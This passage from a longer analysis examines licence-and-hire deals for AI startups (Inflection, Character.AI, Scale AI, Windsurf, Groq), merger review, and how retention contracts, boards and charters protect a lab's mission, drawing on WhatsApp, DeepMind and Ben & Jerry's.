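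Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright had not been an option. It already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want a second one, Pi's users or another trademark. The deal let Microsoft avoid taking these on while still getting access to Inflection's computing clusters. The CMA concluded that the team had continued with its plans for consumer AI inside Microsoft.

The transition agreement is probably the best evidence of what had moved to Microsoft, because Inflection's new employees needed help from its former ones to keep things running.

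Sean White, who replaced Suleyman as chief executive, denies that Microsoft acquired or absorbed the company. "All Microsoft did is they licensed our code and our intellectual property," he said in Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025), adding that Microsoft had received no user data. In the same interview he compared the knowledge needed to train large models to "alchemical texts" that people pass down, and said that Microsoft could now train such models because it had licensed Inflection's code. This is a large concession, because that knowledge was Inflection's main asset.

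Inflection stayed in business and its shareholders kept their shares, but it went from being a lab with one of the world's largest computing clusters to a supplier of business software. By March 2025 it had bought two small companies and was still training models, which it sold to businesses that wanted to keep their data on their own machines. White said Inflection would not compete with companies building systems of 500,000 or a million chips, and he called the race to AGI a distraction. Pi stayed free, but in August 2024 Inflection began to limit how many messages free users could send.

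### Promises that bind only the old company

Inflection was a public benefit corporation. Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan (2023) wrote in *An Inflection point* that the company's purpose included improving human well-being, respecting individual freedoms and making sure its products benefited current and future generations.

Inflection's directors have a duty to weigh that purpose. Microsoft is an ordinary corporation, and its directors took on no such duty when it hired the team. Suleyman may care as much about the purpose as he did before, but he now reports to people who do not have to weigh it. Inflection's current board still has to, but the company no longer tries to build the most powerful models. White told Tech Brew that the corporate form gives people a way to ask, "Why should we trust you?" Users of Copilot, the product most of the team went to work on, do not have the same legal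 basis for asking Microsoft that question.

Inflection could have asked for further terms in the licence, such as a ban on military use. The CMA removed the details of the licence from its decision, so outsiders do not know whether Inflection asked for any. Such a ban would probably not cover what the team built next, and Inflection would have to enforce it against a company that lent it money and hosted its models.

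The founders are also poorly placed to bargain for such terms, because the licensee is their next employer and they are settling their own pay with it at the same time. In an ordinary sale, they might use their last weeks of bargaining power to protect the mission, as DeepMind's founders did.

Inflection AI did keep one promise. In *The new Inflection* (2024), it assured users that it would share no data with third parties without their explicit consent, and White says that Microsoft received none. This promise was easy to keep because the data stayed with Inflection.

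### Later deals with Character.AI, Scale AI, Windsurf and Groq

Four later deals follow the pattern to different degrees. The table gives the terms that the companies announced or the press reported. Obhan and Chimni describe the Windsurf deal, and Warren and Blumenthal (2026), two US senators, set out the main terms of the Groq deal in a letter to Nvidia. The number of engineers who left Groq comes from a Korean report, Kwon's *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전…주주들 "수십억달러 손실"* (2026).

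| Deal | Reported sum | Licence terms | Who moved | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Non-exclusive, for its language-model technology | Founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and about 30 of 130 staff | The chatbot service, which began to rely more on other companies' models |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion, for a 49% non-voting stake | None announced; Meta agreed to buy more of Scale's services | Chief executive Alexandr Wang and a small group of staff | The data business, under a new chief executive |
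| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Non-exclusive | The chief executive and the core research leaders | The IP, product, brand and most of the staff, which the startup Cognition bought within days |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $20 billion | Non-exclusive, for its inference chip designs | Founder Jonathan Ross, the president and 150 to 200 engineers | The company and its cloud service, under a new chief executive |

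Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI labs, fits this pattern least well because Meta bought a 49% stake in it as well as hiring its founder, Alexandr Wang. But the stake was non-voting and gave Meta no formal say over Scale, and Meta's more immediate gain was Wang, who became its AI chief. Scale lost its neutrality once a competitor owned so much of it, and Google and OpenAI, which had both been customers, cut back their work with it.

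Groq, which is unrelated to Musk's Grok, designs chips for inference (running trained models) and competed with Nvidia. *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (Downing, 2026) reports that Groq now plans to install Nvidia racks built on the technology it licensed to Nvidia. Groq still owns its designs and may license them to anyone, but it has become Nvidia's customer for the next version of them.

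Platform companies that expect to leave a startup's liabilities behind may still face lawsuits over its products. A mother in Florida who blamed Character.AI's chatbot for her son's suicide sued both the startup and Google, and in May 2025 a federal judge allowed claims against both companies to proceed.

### Microsoft's IP rights and OpenAI's bid for Windsurf

Before Google made its deal with Windsurf, OpenAI had arranged in the spring of 2025 to buy the whole company for about $3 billion. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI at the time gave it a licence to OpenAI's IP, which would have included Windsurf's technology after the purchase. Microsoft sells GitHub Copilot, which competes directly with Windsurf's coding tool. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that OpenAI did not want Microsoft to have Windsurf's IP and that the two companies disagreed over it. They had not resolved the dispute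 when OpenAI's exclusive negotiating period ended in July, and Google announced its deal immediately afterwards.

These reports rely on unnamed sources, and Microsoft's rights may have been only one of several reasons the deal failed. But the conflict follows from the contract. A licence that covers everything a lab owns also covers whatever the lab buys, which gives a startup that competes with the licensee good reason not to sell. Microsoft's rights could therefore make this acquisition much harder even without a veto over OpenAI's acquisitions.

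A licence-and-hire deal was simpler for Google than buying the company, because Google wanted certain people and the freedom to use what they knew. Google's licence was non-exclusive and Windsurf kept its IP, so Cognition could still buy the rest of the company. Obhan and Chimni conclude that one should ask which capability each buyer acquired rather than who acquired Windsurf.

### The case for these deals

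The main attraction of hiring a startup's team and licensing its technology is that it is faster than buying the company. Adobe agreed to buy the design company Figma in September 2022 and gave up fifteen months later, when British and European regulators objected. A startup's best people may not wait that long, and its technology will age. Inflection's founders moved to Microsoft as soon as their deal became public. The speed advantage is smaller when regulators have few concerns. SpaceX, for example, closed its purchase of Cursor two months after signing.

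Investors have often done well. Inflection's investors made money even though the company had spent two years on a chatbot that, the CMA found, could not keep its users. Nvidia agreed to pay almost three times the $6.9 billion at which a funding round had valued Groq three months earlier. Without these deals, some of the startups would have run out of money, and their shareholders would have received far less.

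The outcome for staff is less certain. Those who move usually get generous offers, and employees who own shares can be paid if the startup distributes its licensing fee. Anyone who stays depends on the board's goodwill or on a second buyer. At Windsurf, many employees at first expected to get little from Google's deal. Cognition then included all of them in its purchase and waived the minimum period they had to work before any of their shares vested.

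Defenders also argue that researchers are free to resign. Microsoft told the CMA that hiring them was ordinary competition in a free labour market, and that Inflection still controlled the commercial future of its own IP. A full acquisition would have ended Inflection's independence, whereas under White the company can still choose its customers and keep its public purpose. That independence has some value to those customers, but less to anyone who hoped Inflection would remain a separate competitor at the frontier.

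### The Groq lawsuit

Two former Groq engineers who had held shares in the company sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery on 2 October 2026. They argue that the Nvidia deal was in effect a sale of the company. Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* lists the defendants as Groq's directors and a former officer, but Kwon, citing foreign press reports, says the suit is against Nvidia and others.

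The engineers complain that the board handed over Groq's technology and workforce without a shareholder vote or a process designed to get the best price. By their account, about $17 billion went to Groq as a licence fee, which created a tax bill, and about $3 billion went to certain executives and employees as restricted Nvidia stock. They say the deal left ordinary shareholders with little more than a shell and cost them billions of dollars.

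If Nvidia had bought Groq's shares, the shareholders would have received the money directly and paid tax on their gains. A licence fee is income for Groq, which owes corporate tax before it can pay anything out, and shareholders may then owe tax on what they receive. At the federal rate of 21%, the corporate tax on $17 billion would be about $3.6 billion before any deductions. That alone could account for the "billions" in the complaint, though Groq's past losses would reduce the tax.

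The claim about the vote is harder to support. Delaware law requires shareholders to approve a sale, lease or exchange of "all or substantially all" of a company's assets. Groq still owns its designs and can license them again, and employees are not assets that a company can sell, so the law, read literally, may not apply. The engineers' best answer is that courts also consider whether a transaction strikes at the heart of the company's business, and a chip company that loses its founder and most of its designers has arguably lost its business. Warren and Blumenthal quote a description of the deal as giving Nvidia "all of Groq's assets", which helps the engineers if it reflects how the parties saw the deal.

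Former shareholders may have a better chance with the $3 billion in stock. Delaware judges rarely second-guess a board's business decisions, but they look much more closely when the people who approved or negotiated a deal stood to gain from it personally. Groq's leaders were in effect dividing Nvidia's money between the company and the staff Nvidia wanted, possibly including themselves. Nvidia would reply that the stock pays for future work, so former shareholders have no claim to it. The court would then have to decide how much of the stock was part of the price.

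Groq says the suit has no merit. According to Kwon, the company intends to fight it and maintains that the agreement brought substantial value to Groq, its investors and its employees. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

If the engineers win, boards will probably hold votes on later deals of this kind, or at least document a search for other bidders. A vote would give shareholders more say over the price, but it would do little for a lab's mission unless a foundation or another guardian held enough shares to affect the result. Groq's shareholders also had no right to have a court value their shares, whereas Cursor's did because SpaceX bought the company through a merger.

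### Merger control in Britain and the United States

The CMA decided in September 2024 that the Inflection deal was a merger it could review. Under British law, the test is whether two "enterprises" have stopped being distinct. An enterprise is the activities of a business, or part of them, whatever legal entity carries them on. Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets", which anyone could have assembled by hiring staff and buying a licence. Employees had resigned one by one, some had stayed or gone elsewhere, and no offer depended on the others. Microsoft said it had taken the licence only so that its new employees could work without fear of a lawsuit.

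The CMA noted that Microsoft had gained a team that could start work at once, with shared know-how, existing projects and established ways of working that it could not have bought piece by piece. It reasoned that the team is the core of any business that builds these models, because AI technology becomes obsolete without constant development. It concluded that hiring Inflection's core team would have been enough on its own, and that the licence only strengthened the case.

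This reasoning is sound on substance, but some deals would still fall outside the CMA's jurisdiction. The CMA also needed either a certain level of British turnover or a combined share of at least 25% of some market, with an increase from the deal. It measured market share by visits to chatbot websites, and it counted OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's because it thought Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. Pi added between zero and five percentage points. A platform company without a chatbot might have hired the same team without giving the CMA jurisdiction.

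The CMA then cleared the deal because Pi was too weak to put real pressure on Copilot, ChatGPT or other competitors. By then the team had worked at Microsoft for more than five months. If the CMA had found a problem, it could hardly have ordered them to return to their old jobs. Germany's competition authority agreed later in 2024 that the deal was a merger, but could not review it because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

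American law has a wider gap. Companies must notify the government before large purchases of assets or voting shares and then wait, usually for 30 days. Hiring people does not count as buying assets, a non-exclusive licence generally does not either, and non-voting shares like Meta's in Scale AI are exempt. Antitrust agencies can still challenge an unreported deal that harms competition, but they have to find out about it and start a case after the people have moved.

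US officials are paying more attention to these deals. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the Character.AI deal to avoid review. In January 2026, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said his agency would look at such deals too. Warren and Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia's chief executive in March 2026 that the Groq agreement "appears to be structured to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators". In October, Kwon reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether the Groq deal had bypassed merger review and restricted competition.

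Kazimirov, in the competition-policy publication ProMarket, calls the Groq deal a quasi-merger and places it in a pattern of regulatory evasion by Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The pattern is real, but calling it evasion is a claim about motive, and Microsoft had a plausible commercial reason not to want the rest of Inflection. Regulators don't need to prove motive if they follow the CMA and examine what was transferred between the companies.

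### Meta, Manus and the Chinese government

China's government has reversed a completed acquisition by using its power to decide who may take technology and staff beyond its control. This power is separate from competition review, in which authorities mostly consider whether a deal will harm customers.

Manus is an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), the company raised $75 million in a round led by the American firm Benchmark in May 2025, then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and re-established itself in Singapore, which let it avoid US limits on investment in Chinese AI. Meta bought the company on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion.

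China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus on national security grounds, even though Meta is American and Manus was by then Singaporean. China Money Network links the order to China's efforts to stop American companies from acquiring Chinese AI talent and IP. By June 2026, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its staff to phase out the product, and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*).

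The review ended with Manus leaving Meta. On 11 August Manus told users it was returning to independent operation and would delete data that certain users had generated since the day Meta bought it, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Manus cited "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" without naming them. Stanciuc (2026), in *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*, dates the deletion to 24 August. In *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper China Daily called the separation a rare unwinding of a high-profile cross-border technology deal.

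The order could not undo what Meta's engineers had already learned. A licence-and-hire deal would have been even harder to reverse, because Meta would have had a copy of the code and employees on individual contracts, with no shares to give up. A government that wants to keep AI talent at home therefore has reason to act before people move, for example by restricting technology exports or the travel of key staff.

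## Keeping founders and researchers after the sale

A buyer can own a lab's weights and code, but the people who built them can resign at any time. Buyers therefore make a large part of the founders' money depend on staying and, where the law allows, restrict what people can do after they leave. These terms also affect the lab's mission by influencing whether the people who care most about it stay and how freely they object.

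### The tools and whom they bind

Founders have usually owned most of their shares outright for years by the time of a sale. A buyer that restarts vesting converts part of the price into shares in the parent, which the founders must earn again by working there. An earn-out pays part of the price later, if the founders stay or meet targets. Targets can pull a lab away from its purpose, since founders paid for revenue, for example, have a reason to release products early. They are also risky for the founders, because the parent sets the budget and can make a target unattainable.

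A retention bonus is simpler. The parent pays cash to chosen employees who are still employed on a given date, which suits researchers who own few shares. In a holdback, the buyer keeps part of the price for a year or more, mainly in case the sellers made false statements about the company. After Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it held some of founder Jan Koum's shares in escrow for this purpose. A holdback helps retain people only if the contract also requires them to stay employed to receive the payment.

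Good-leaver and bad-leaver terms determine what happens to someone's shares when they leave. In a typical English contract, good leavers, who fall ill or lose their jobs through no fault of their own, get full value for their shares, while bad leavers, who resign early or commit misconduct, get little. American contracts often have a similar effect, because all the shares vest at once if the company dismisses someone without "cause" or the person resigns for "good reason".

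Much depends on the definition of "good reason". If it covers only pay cuts and forced relocations, a founder who resigns because the parent broke a promise about weapons leaves on the same terms as one who resigns for personal reasons.

| Tool | Whom it usually binds | What a leaver loses |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted vesting | Founders and senior staff with shares | Shares that have not vested |
| Earn-out | Sellers who go on working, mainly founders | Later instalments of the price |
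| Holdback | All sellers, including investors | Usually nothing, unless payment depends on employment |
| Retention bonus | Staff the parent chooses | The bonus |
| Non-compete | Anyone who signed, where the law allows it | Months or years of work for competitors |
| Ban on recruiting colleagues | Mainly founders and managers | The chance to take the team along |

Nearly all of these terms constrain the people who sold the lab or work in it. The definition of "good reason" is the founders' main way to impose financial consequences on the parent for its own conduct.

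### How the cost of leaving falls

Suppose a parent gives a founder $200 million of its shares, vesting monthly over 48 months with a one-year cliff. The cliff means nothing vests until the end of month 12, when a quarter of the shares vest at once. After that, about $4.17 million vests each month. A founder who leaves at month 30 has earned 30/48 of the award, or $125 million, and forfeits the other $75 million.

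A parent company can give employees a reason to stay longer by having more of their award vest near the end. When Facebook (2014) hired WhatsApp's founders, about 20% of the shares it gave them vested after the first year, 5% in each of the next eight quarters, and about 10% in each of the last four. The table applies both schedules to the same $200 million.

| Founder leaves at | Forfeits, even monthly vesting | Forfeits, WhatsApp's schedule |
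|---|---|---|
| Month 11 | $200 million | $200 million |
| Month 12 | $150 million | $160 million |
| Month 24 | $100 million | $120 million |
| Month 30 | $75 million | $100 million |
| Month 36 | $50 million | $80 million |
| Month 42 | $25 million | $40 million |
| Month 48 | Nothing | Nothing |

These figures assume a constant share price. If the price doubled by month 30, the founder on the even schedule would lose $150 million by leaving. But that founder would also hold $250 million of vested shares, and might not care much about earning a few million more.

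A competitor that wants to hire the founder can wait until most of the founder's shares have vested. It would struggle to replace $200 million in unvested shares in the first year, but by month 42 it would need to replace only $25 million. Parent companies know this and often grant new shares before the old ones finish vesting. Founders have the most bargaining power at that point, and could ask for better protection of the mission as well as more stock.

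### Non-competes in California and England

Because California does not enforce most non-competes, a researcher can leave a San Francisco lab and join a competitor the next day, as long as they don't take the lab's trade secrets. Founders have less freedom because the law makes an exception for people who sell a business. Owners who sell all their shares can agree not to run a similar business in the same area for as long as the buyer continues the one they sold. A buyer cannot safely extend this exception to the whole staff by giving them a few shares before the sale. California courts have also refused to enforce clauses in ordinary employment contracts that ban recruiting colleagues, though sellers of a business can accept such a ban as part of the sale.

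English courts enforce reasonable non-competes, but rarely hold employees to one for more than a year. Former DeepMind researchers in London have described non-competes of up to twelve months on full pay. In that time, a researcher's knowledge of how to build the newest models can lose much of its value.

English courts accept longer non-compete restrictions on people who have sold a business than on employees, and they let the buyer withhold part of the price if the seller breaches them. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld a contract under which the seller of an advertising group lost later instalments of the price because he had broken his promise not to compete. A parent company with such a clause can therefore keep the remaining payments without seeking an injunction.

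Under English law, an employer that seriously breaches an employment contract generally cannot enforce the contract's non-compete against someone who resigns over the breach. Founders whose employment contracts ban military work might therefore be free to join a competitor if the parent company broke that ban. Buyers can reduce this risk by putting a second non-compete in the sale agreement, which is a separate contract.

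### How many people leave

The best evidence on departures concerns ordinary employees. Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used US census records on about 3,700 purchases of high-tech startups between 1990 and 2011. He compared 230,000 people who joined a buyer through an acquisition with 1.6 million people whom the same buyers hired directly in the same year, matching the two groups by earnings, age and gender. He left out founders and the earliest employees, and counted only people who worked for the buyer for at least two quarters.

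In the year after the purchase, 34% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires. The gap then narrowed because the people who disliked their new employer had mostly left. Kim notes that buyers typically offer acquired workers shares that vest over three or four years, and often add a non-compete, yet many still left. More might have left without those terms, but the study did not test this.

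Kim's explanation is that acquired workers, unlike ordinary hires, did not choose their new employer. To test this, he scored each company by how often its former employees had moved to young firms rather than established ones. Acquired workers whose startup scored higher than the buyer were roughly 50% more likely to leave in the first year than those whose startup did not. The same mismatch made no clear difference to whether ordinary hires left. High earners were especially likely to leave, which is a risk for companies that buy a lab for its best researchers.

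The records do not show who resigned and who lost their job, though leavers from both groups were about equally likely to become unemployed. The numbers are also hard to apply to AI. Researchers at a frontier lab get far better outside offers than most people in the sample, but they have much more unvested stock to lose, so their departure rate could be higher or lower than 34%.

In the published version, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, Kim found a smaller gap when the founders stayed and when the buyer kept the startup separate. Both were true of DeepMind in its early years under Google. The finding does not prove that founders who stay persuade others to stay, since both groups may stay because the acquisition is going well. But it gives a buyer a commercial reason to offer a lab autonomy, even if the buyer does not care about the lab's mission.

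In a later study, *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, Kim (2020) used similar census data and found that acquisitions substantially increased the rate at which acquired employees founded companies. He suggests that a new owner may give their ideas low priority, so they pursue them elsewhere.

A parent can also benefit from keeping people it has little use for. *Startup Acquisitions* (2023) models two competing companies that can each buy a startup for its employees. The purchase raises the buyer's profits and lowers the competitor's, so it can happen even when it is inefficient overall. A parent that keeps researchers mainly to deny them to a rival may pay them very well and give them no say in what it builds.

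### What Facebook promised WhatsApp

The founders of WhatsApp, a messaging company rather than an AI lab, tried to use a retention contract to protect a principle, and much of the contract is public. Jan Koum and Brian Acton started the company in 2009, vowed to keep it free of advertisements, and charged users 99 cents a year. Koum turned down Mark Zuckerberg's first approach in 2012 because Facebook made its money from advertising, according to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Negotiation in the news*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting.

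The founders agreed to sell in February 2014 for $19 billion, when WhatsApp had revenue of about $20 million. Even if all 450 million users had paid the fee, Facebook would have needed more than forty years to earn back the price. In its announcement of the deal, which did not mention advertising, Facebook (2014) said that WhatsApp would operate independently, keep its brand and its Mountain View headquarters, and remain separate from Facebook's Messenger app. Koum would join Facebook's board.

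Zuckerberg promised the founders that WhatsApp would stay free of ads, the Harvard Program on Negotiation reports. They did not turn that promise into a contractual ban. Acton conceded in court in May 2025 that he had sold without a firm commitment against ads, according to *Did WhatsApp really need Meta?* He also said he had understood that the price probably reflected plans to run ads. Meta, formerly Facebook, had called him to testify to show that WhatsApp never meant to compete with it in social networking or advertising, according to The Star's *WhatsApp had no plans to vie with Facebook, co-founder says* (2025).

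Acton told a class at Stanford in 2019 that he had to think of his 50 employees and his investors, and that as a minority owner he lacked "the full clout to say no", Fortune (2019) reported. Other shareholders can thus limit a founder's bargaining power. They may want to accept a very high price, and they gain nothing from a term that protects the mission but lowers the price.

### The clause on making money

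Facebook gave Koum about 24.9 million share units and Acton about 12.6 million, together roughly four-fifths of the stock it had set aside to keep WhatsApp's founders and staff. Facebook's proxy statement for 2015 valued Koum's award at $1.93 billion and listed his salary as $1. The founders' main protection was a good-reason clause. All their units would vest at once if they resigned for good reason or if Facebook dismissed them without cause. According to the Harvard Program on Negotiation, they could leave with their unvested stock if Facebook imposed "additional monetization initiatives", such as ads.

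Under this clause, Facebook could still introduce advertising if it was willing to hand over the founders' remaining shares and lose both founders. Fewer shares remained after each vesting date, so Facebook could reduce the cost by waiting.

The procedure for disputes favoured Facebook. Under Facebook's *Form of Notice of Non-Plan Restricted Stock Unit Award*, the compensation committee of the company's board interpreted the award, and its decisions were final unless they contradicted an express term. The founders also had rights under an arbitration agreement, which could have allowed them to take a dispute to someone outside the company. By its terms, the form, together with the offer letter, replaced all earlier discussions about the award, so a founder could not easily rely on what Zuckerberg had said over dinner.

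Pressure on the founders grew in 2016. WhatsApp dropped its annual fee in January, and in August it announced that it would share users' phone numbers and other data with Facebook. Facebook later moved WhatsApp's 200 employees from Mountain View to its own campus, contrary to what it had said in 2014. Koum and Acton suggested other ways to make money, but Zuckerberg and his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, judged these proposals insufficient and pressed for ads.

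### The founders' exits

Acton resigned in September 2017. According to the Harvard Program on Negotiation, he tried to use the clause to collect his remaining shares but gave up when Facebook threatened to fight him. Facebook had not yet put ads into WhatsApp, so it could have argued that discussing a plan was not the same as carrying it out. A founder who wants to leave before the harm happens needs a clause that covers plans and instructions as well as finished products.

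Acton left behind shares worth about $900 million according to the Harvard account, or $850 million according to Fortune. On the published schedule, he would have had about 5.5 million shares left to vest, most of them in the following year. From February 2018, he would have earned about twice as many shares for each quarter he worked as before.

Koum announced his departure on 30 April 2018. Fortune (2018) calculated that he would forfeit 5.8 million shares, worth $997.5 million, if he left before 15 May without good reason. The Harvard Program on Negotiation puts the figure at about $400 million. That is close to the value of his final instalment alone, which would make sense if he stayed employed long enough to collect the shares due in May and August.

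The clause may still have helped to delay advertising. Meta did not show ads in WhatsApp until June 2025, more than seven years after Koum announced his exit. But the clause had stopped mattering long before then, so Meta must have had other reasons for waiting, including its growing income from businesses that message their customers.

### The European fine

A regulator imposed the only large penalty connected with Facebook's statements at the time of the sale. In 2014, Facebook told the European Commission during its merger review that it could not reliably and automatically match WhatsApp users with Facebook accounts. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link them. The Commission found that the matching was technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook's staff knew it. It fined the company €110 million in May 2017, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Facebook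 €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017).

The Commission fined Facebook for misleading it, not for sharing the data. The merger approval stood because the Commission had already considered what would happen if matching users across the two services were possible. It had also found in 2014 that the deal raised no competition concerns even if Facebook introduced ads on WhatsApp. The founders therefore had no reason to expect merger control to protect their principle. The fine was well under 1% of the purchase price, too small to make Facebook regret the deal.

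The case suggests a way to make a promise more enforceable. A parent can be penalized for falsely describing its plans to a regulator during a merger review, whereas a press release about the same plans may not bind it at all. But this works only for statements that were untrue when the parent made them, so it doesn't cover a parent that sincerely plans to leave a lab alone and later changes its mind.

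### DeepMind's founders

In 2019, Hodson reported that DeepMind's founders and early employees were nearing the end of their earn-outs, when they could leave with all their gains from the sale. Hassabis's stock was probably worth around £100 million. A source close to the company suggested that Alphabet had pushed back the founders' earn-outs by two years.

Hodson does not explain how Alphabet did this. A parent company normally cannot postpone a promised payment without the other side's agreement, so the founders may have accepted the delay in exchange for something else, or the original contract may have allowed it. If the source is right, the founders were bargaining for independence from a company that still controlled a large part of their wealth. The extra two years would have run until about 2021, when Google ended the talks. The dates may be a coincidence, and the plan to leave together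 shows that the money did not stop them from considering it.

The loyalty of DeepMind's staff gave Hassabis some power. Hodson wrote that people rarely left, and could name only a handful of recent departures, including three AI engineers since the start of 2019. But retention terms can weaken such power without changing the founder's own contract. If Hassabis had left, researchers with unvested Google shares would have had to give them up to follow him, and a ban on recruiting colleagues could have prevented him from asking them to join him.

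Mustafa Suleyman's departure had different causes, at least in part. He went on leave from DeepMind in August 2019 and moved to a job in AI policy and products at Google a few months later. In 2021, after press reports that staff had complained about his management, he said he had driven people too hard and apologised. He left Google in January 2022 and started Inflection soon afterwards. There is no public evidence that Google moved him because of his views on ethics or independence. Still, his move shows why a parent's retention figures can mislead anyone concerned about a lab's mission, since Google could count him as retained after he had left DeepMind.

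### When staying protects the mission

Koum and Acton kept ads out of WhatsApp while they ran it. After they left, Facebook put one of its own executives in charge and asked him to find a more lucrative business model. Founders who stay can refuse to build something, offer alternatives and remind new managers of what the parent company promised. Koum and Acton's contracts helped them do this, because Facebook could not keep their unvested shares if it dismissed them without cause.

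Ordinary staff rarely have that protection. Facebook's standard award form cancels all unvested shares when someone's service ends "for any reason", unless additional terms provide otherwise. A researcher on such terms who speaks out against a military contract risks losing both their job and several years of pay. Staff can reduce the risk by acting together, as hundreds did at Google in 2026, but many others probably did not join them because they had unvested shares to lose.

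Money can also keep senior people quiet. Neither Koum nor Acton confronted Zuckerberg about his handling of the partnership, according to the Harvard Program on Negotiation, and Acton urged people to delete Facebook only after he had resigned. According to the same account, they may instead have kept quiet because they thought they would lose and wanted to stay on good terms with him. Some companies have also used money to discourage criticism from people who leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take away departing employees' vested shares if they would not sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public.

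Acton's later criticism was more credible because he had given up $900 million in shares over the disagreement. He also put money into Signal, a competing messaging app run by a nonprofit, which gave users an alternative. A founder who leaves with money and the freedom to speak may protect the mission better than one who stays but has stopped objecting.

A good-reason clause can pay founders in full to resign when the parent does what they most wanted to prevent, so they leave just as their opposition is needed. Founders could instead ask for an outside arbitrator to decide quickly whether the parent has broken its promise, while their shares continue to vest. They could then object without resigning. Buyers will worry that founders might invent a dispute to gain time or money, so the promise has to be narrow enough for an arbitrator to judge.

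Extending the clause to the research team would probably deter the parent more than a larger payment to the founders. A platform company can withstand losing two executives and a billion dollars of stock, but it may not be able to replace a hundred researchers who leave together and take their shares. In November 2023, OpenAI's board learned how strong such a threat can be when most of the staff said they might follow Altman to Microsoft.

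## Boards, trusts and charters that guard a mission

Founders eventually leave, so some try to entrust the mission to a board, trust or outside panel that will outlast them. That body's power depends on who appoints, pays and can remove it, what it can block, and who can sue if the parent company ignores it. The longest-running test inside an acquired company is at Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice-cream maker that the consumer-goods group Unilever bought in 2000.

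### The contract at Ben & Jerry's

The ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's is relevant to AI labs because its merger agreement is public and judges have ruled on it. The company had outside shareholders when it was sold, so it filed the agreement with the US securities regulator. Outsiders cannot study DeepMind's Ethics Board in the same way.

Unilever paid $326 million for Ben & Jerry's and agreed that the company would keep its own board. Independent directors, who chose their own successors, held most of the seats. The board was primarily responsible for the social mission and for protecting the brand, and Unilever for finance and operations. Unilever could also hire and dismiss the chief executive after consulting the board in good faith.

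Ben & Jerry's and Unilever kept their disagreements out of court for two decades. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, a decision that involved both its mission and its business. In June 2022 Unilever arranged to sell the Israeli business, with the rights to the brand there, to the businessman Avi Zinger, who would keep selling in the West Bank. Ben & Jerry's sued to block the deal, arguing that its founders had insisted on explicit contract language to protect the brand's integrity, Fortune (2022) reported. A federal judge refused to stop the sale because he found the claimed harm too speculative, and the companies settled in December 2022.

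The board sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement by blocking public statements in support of Palestinians during the war in Gaza. In March 2025 it added that Unilever had decided, without properly consulting the board, to remove the chief executive, David Stever, because of his commitment to the social mission. Unilever replied that it had repeatedly tried to follow the correct process and that the board had made a confidential career conversation public.

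Even if the board's account is right, the agreement gave the board little protection. Unilever had to consult the directors, but they had no veto, so Unilever could lawfully have dismissed Stever against their advice once it had consulted them. The chief executive decides every day how much of the mission is carried out, so the founders had left the most important appointment to the parent.

### The spin-off into Magnum

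Unilever spun off its ice-cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a 19.9% stake, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Jerry Greenfield, one of the two founders of Ben & Jerry's, had resigned in September, saying the company had lost its independence.

Magnum then introduced a nine-year limit on directors' terms and counted time already served, which made the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors ineligible. The board asked the court to stop the removals, FoodBev reported, but by late January 2026 six of its eight members had gone. The remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

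Magnum argues that the directors had become ineligible and that it acted within its contractual rights (ConfectioneryNews, *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle*, 2026). Term limits are common on company boards, and Mittal had served since 2008. Magnum also said that an audit had found weak financial controls at the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the charity the brand funds. The foundation says that Unilever and Magnum stopped paying money they had approved under the acquisition agreement (McQuiston, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*, 2026). In March 2026 Mittal sued Unilever for defamation, alleging that it had threatened to tell the public she was leaving over financial misconduct if she did not resign (Bloomberg Law, *Former Ben & Jerry’s Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation*, 2026).

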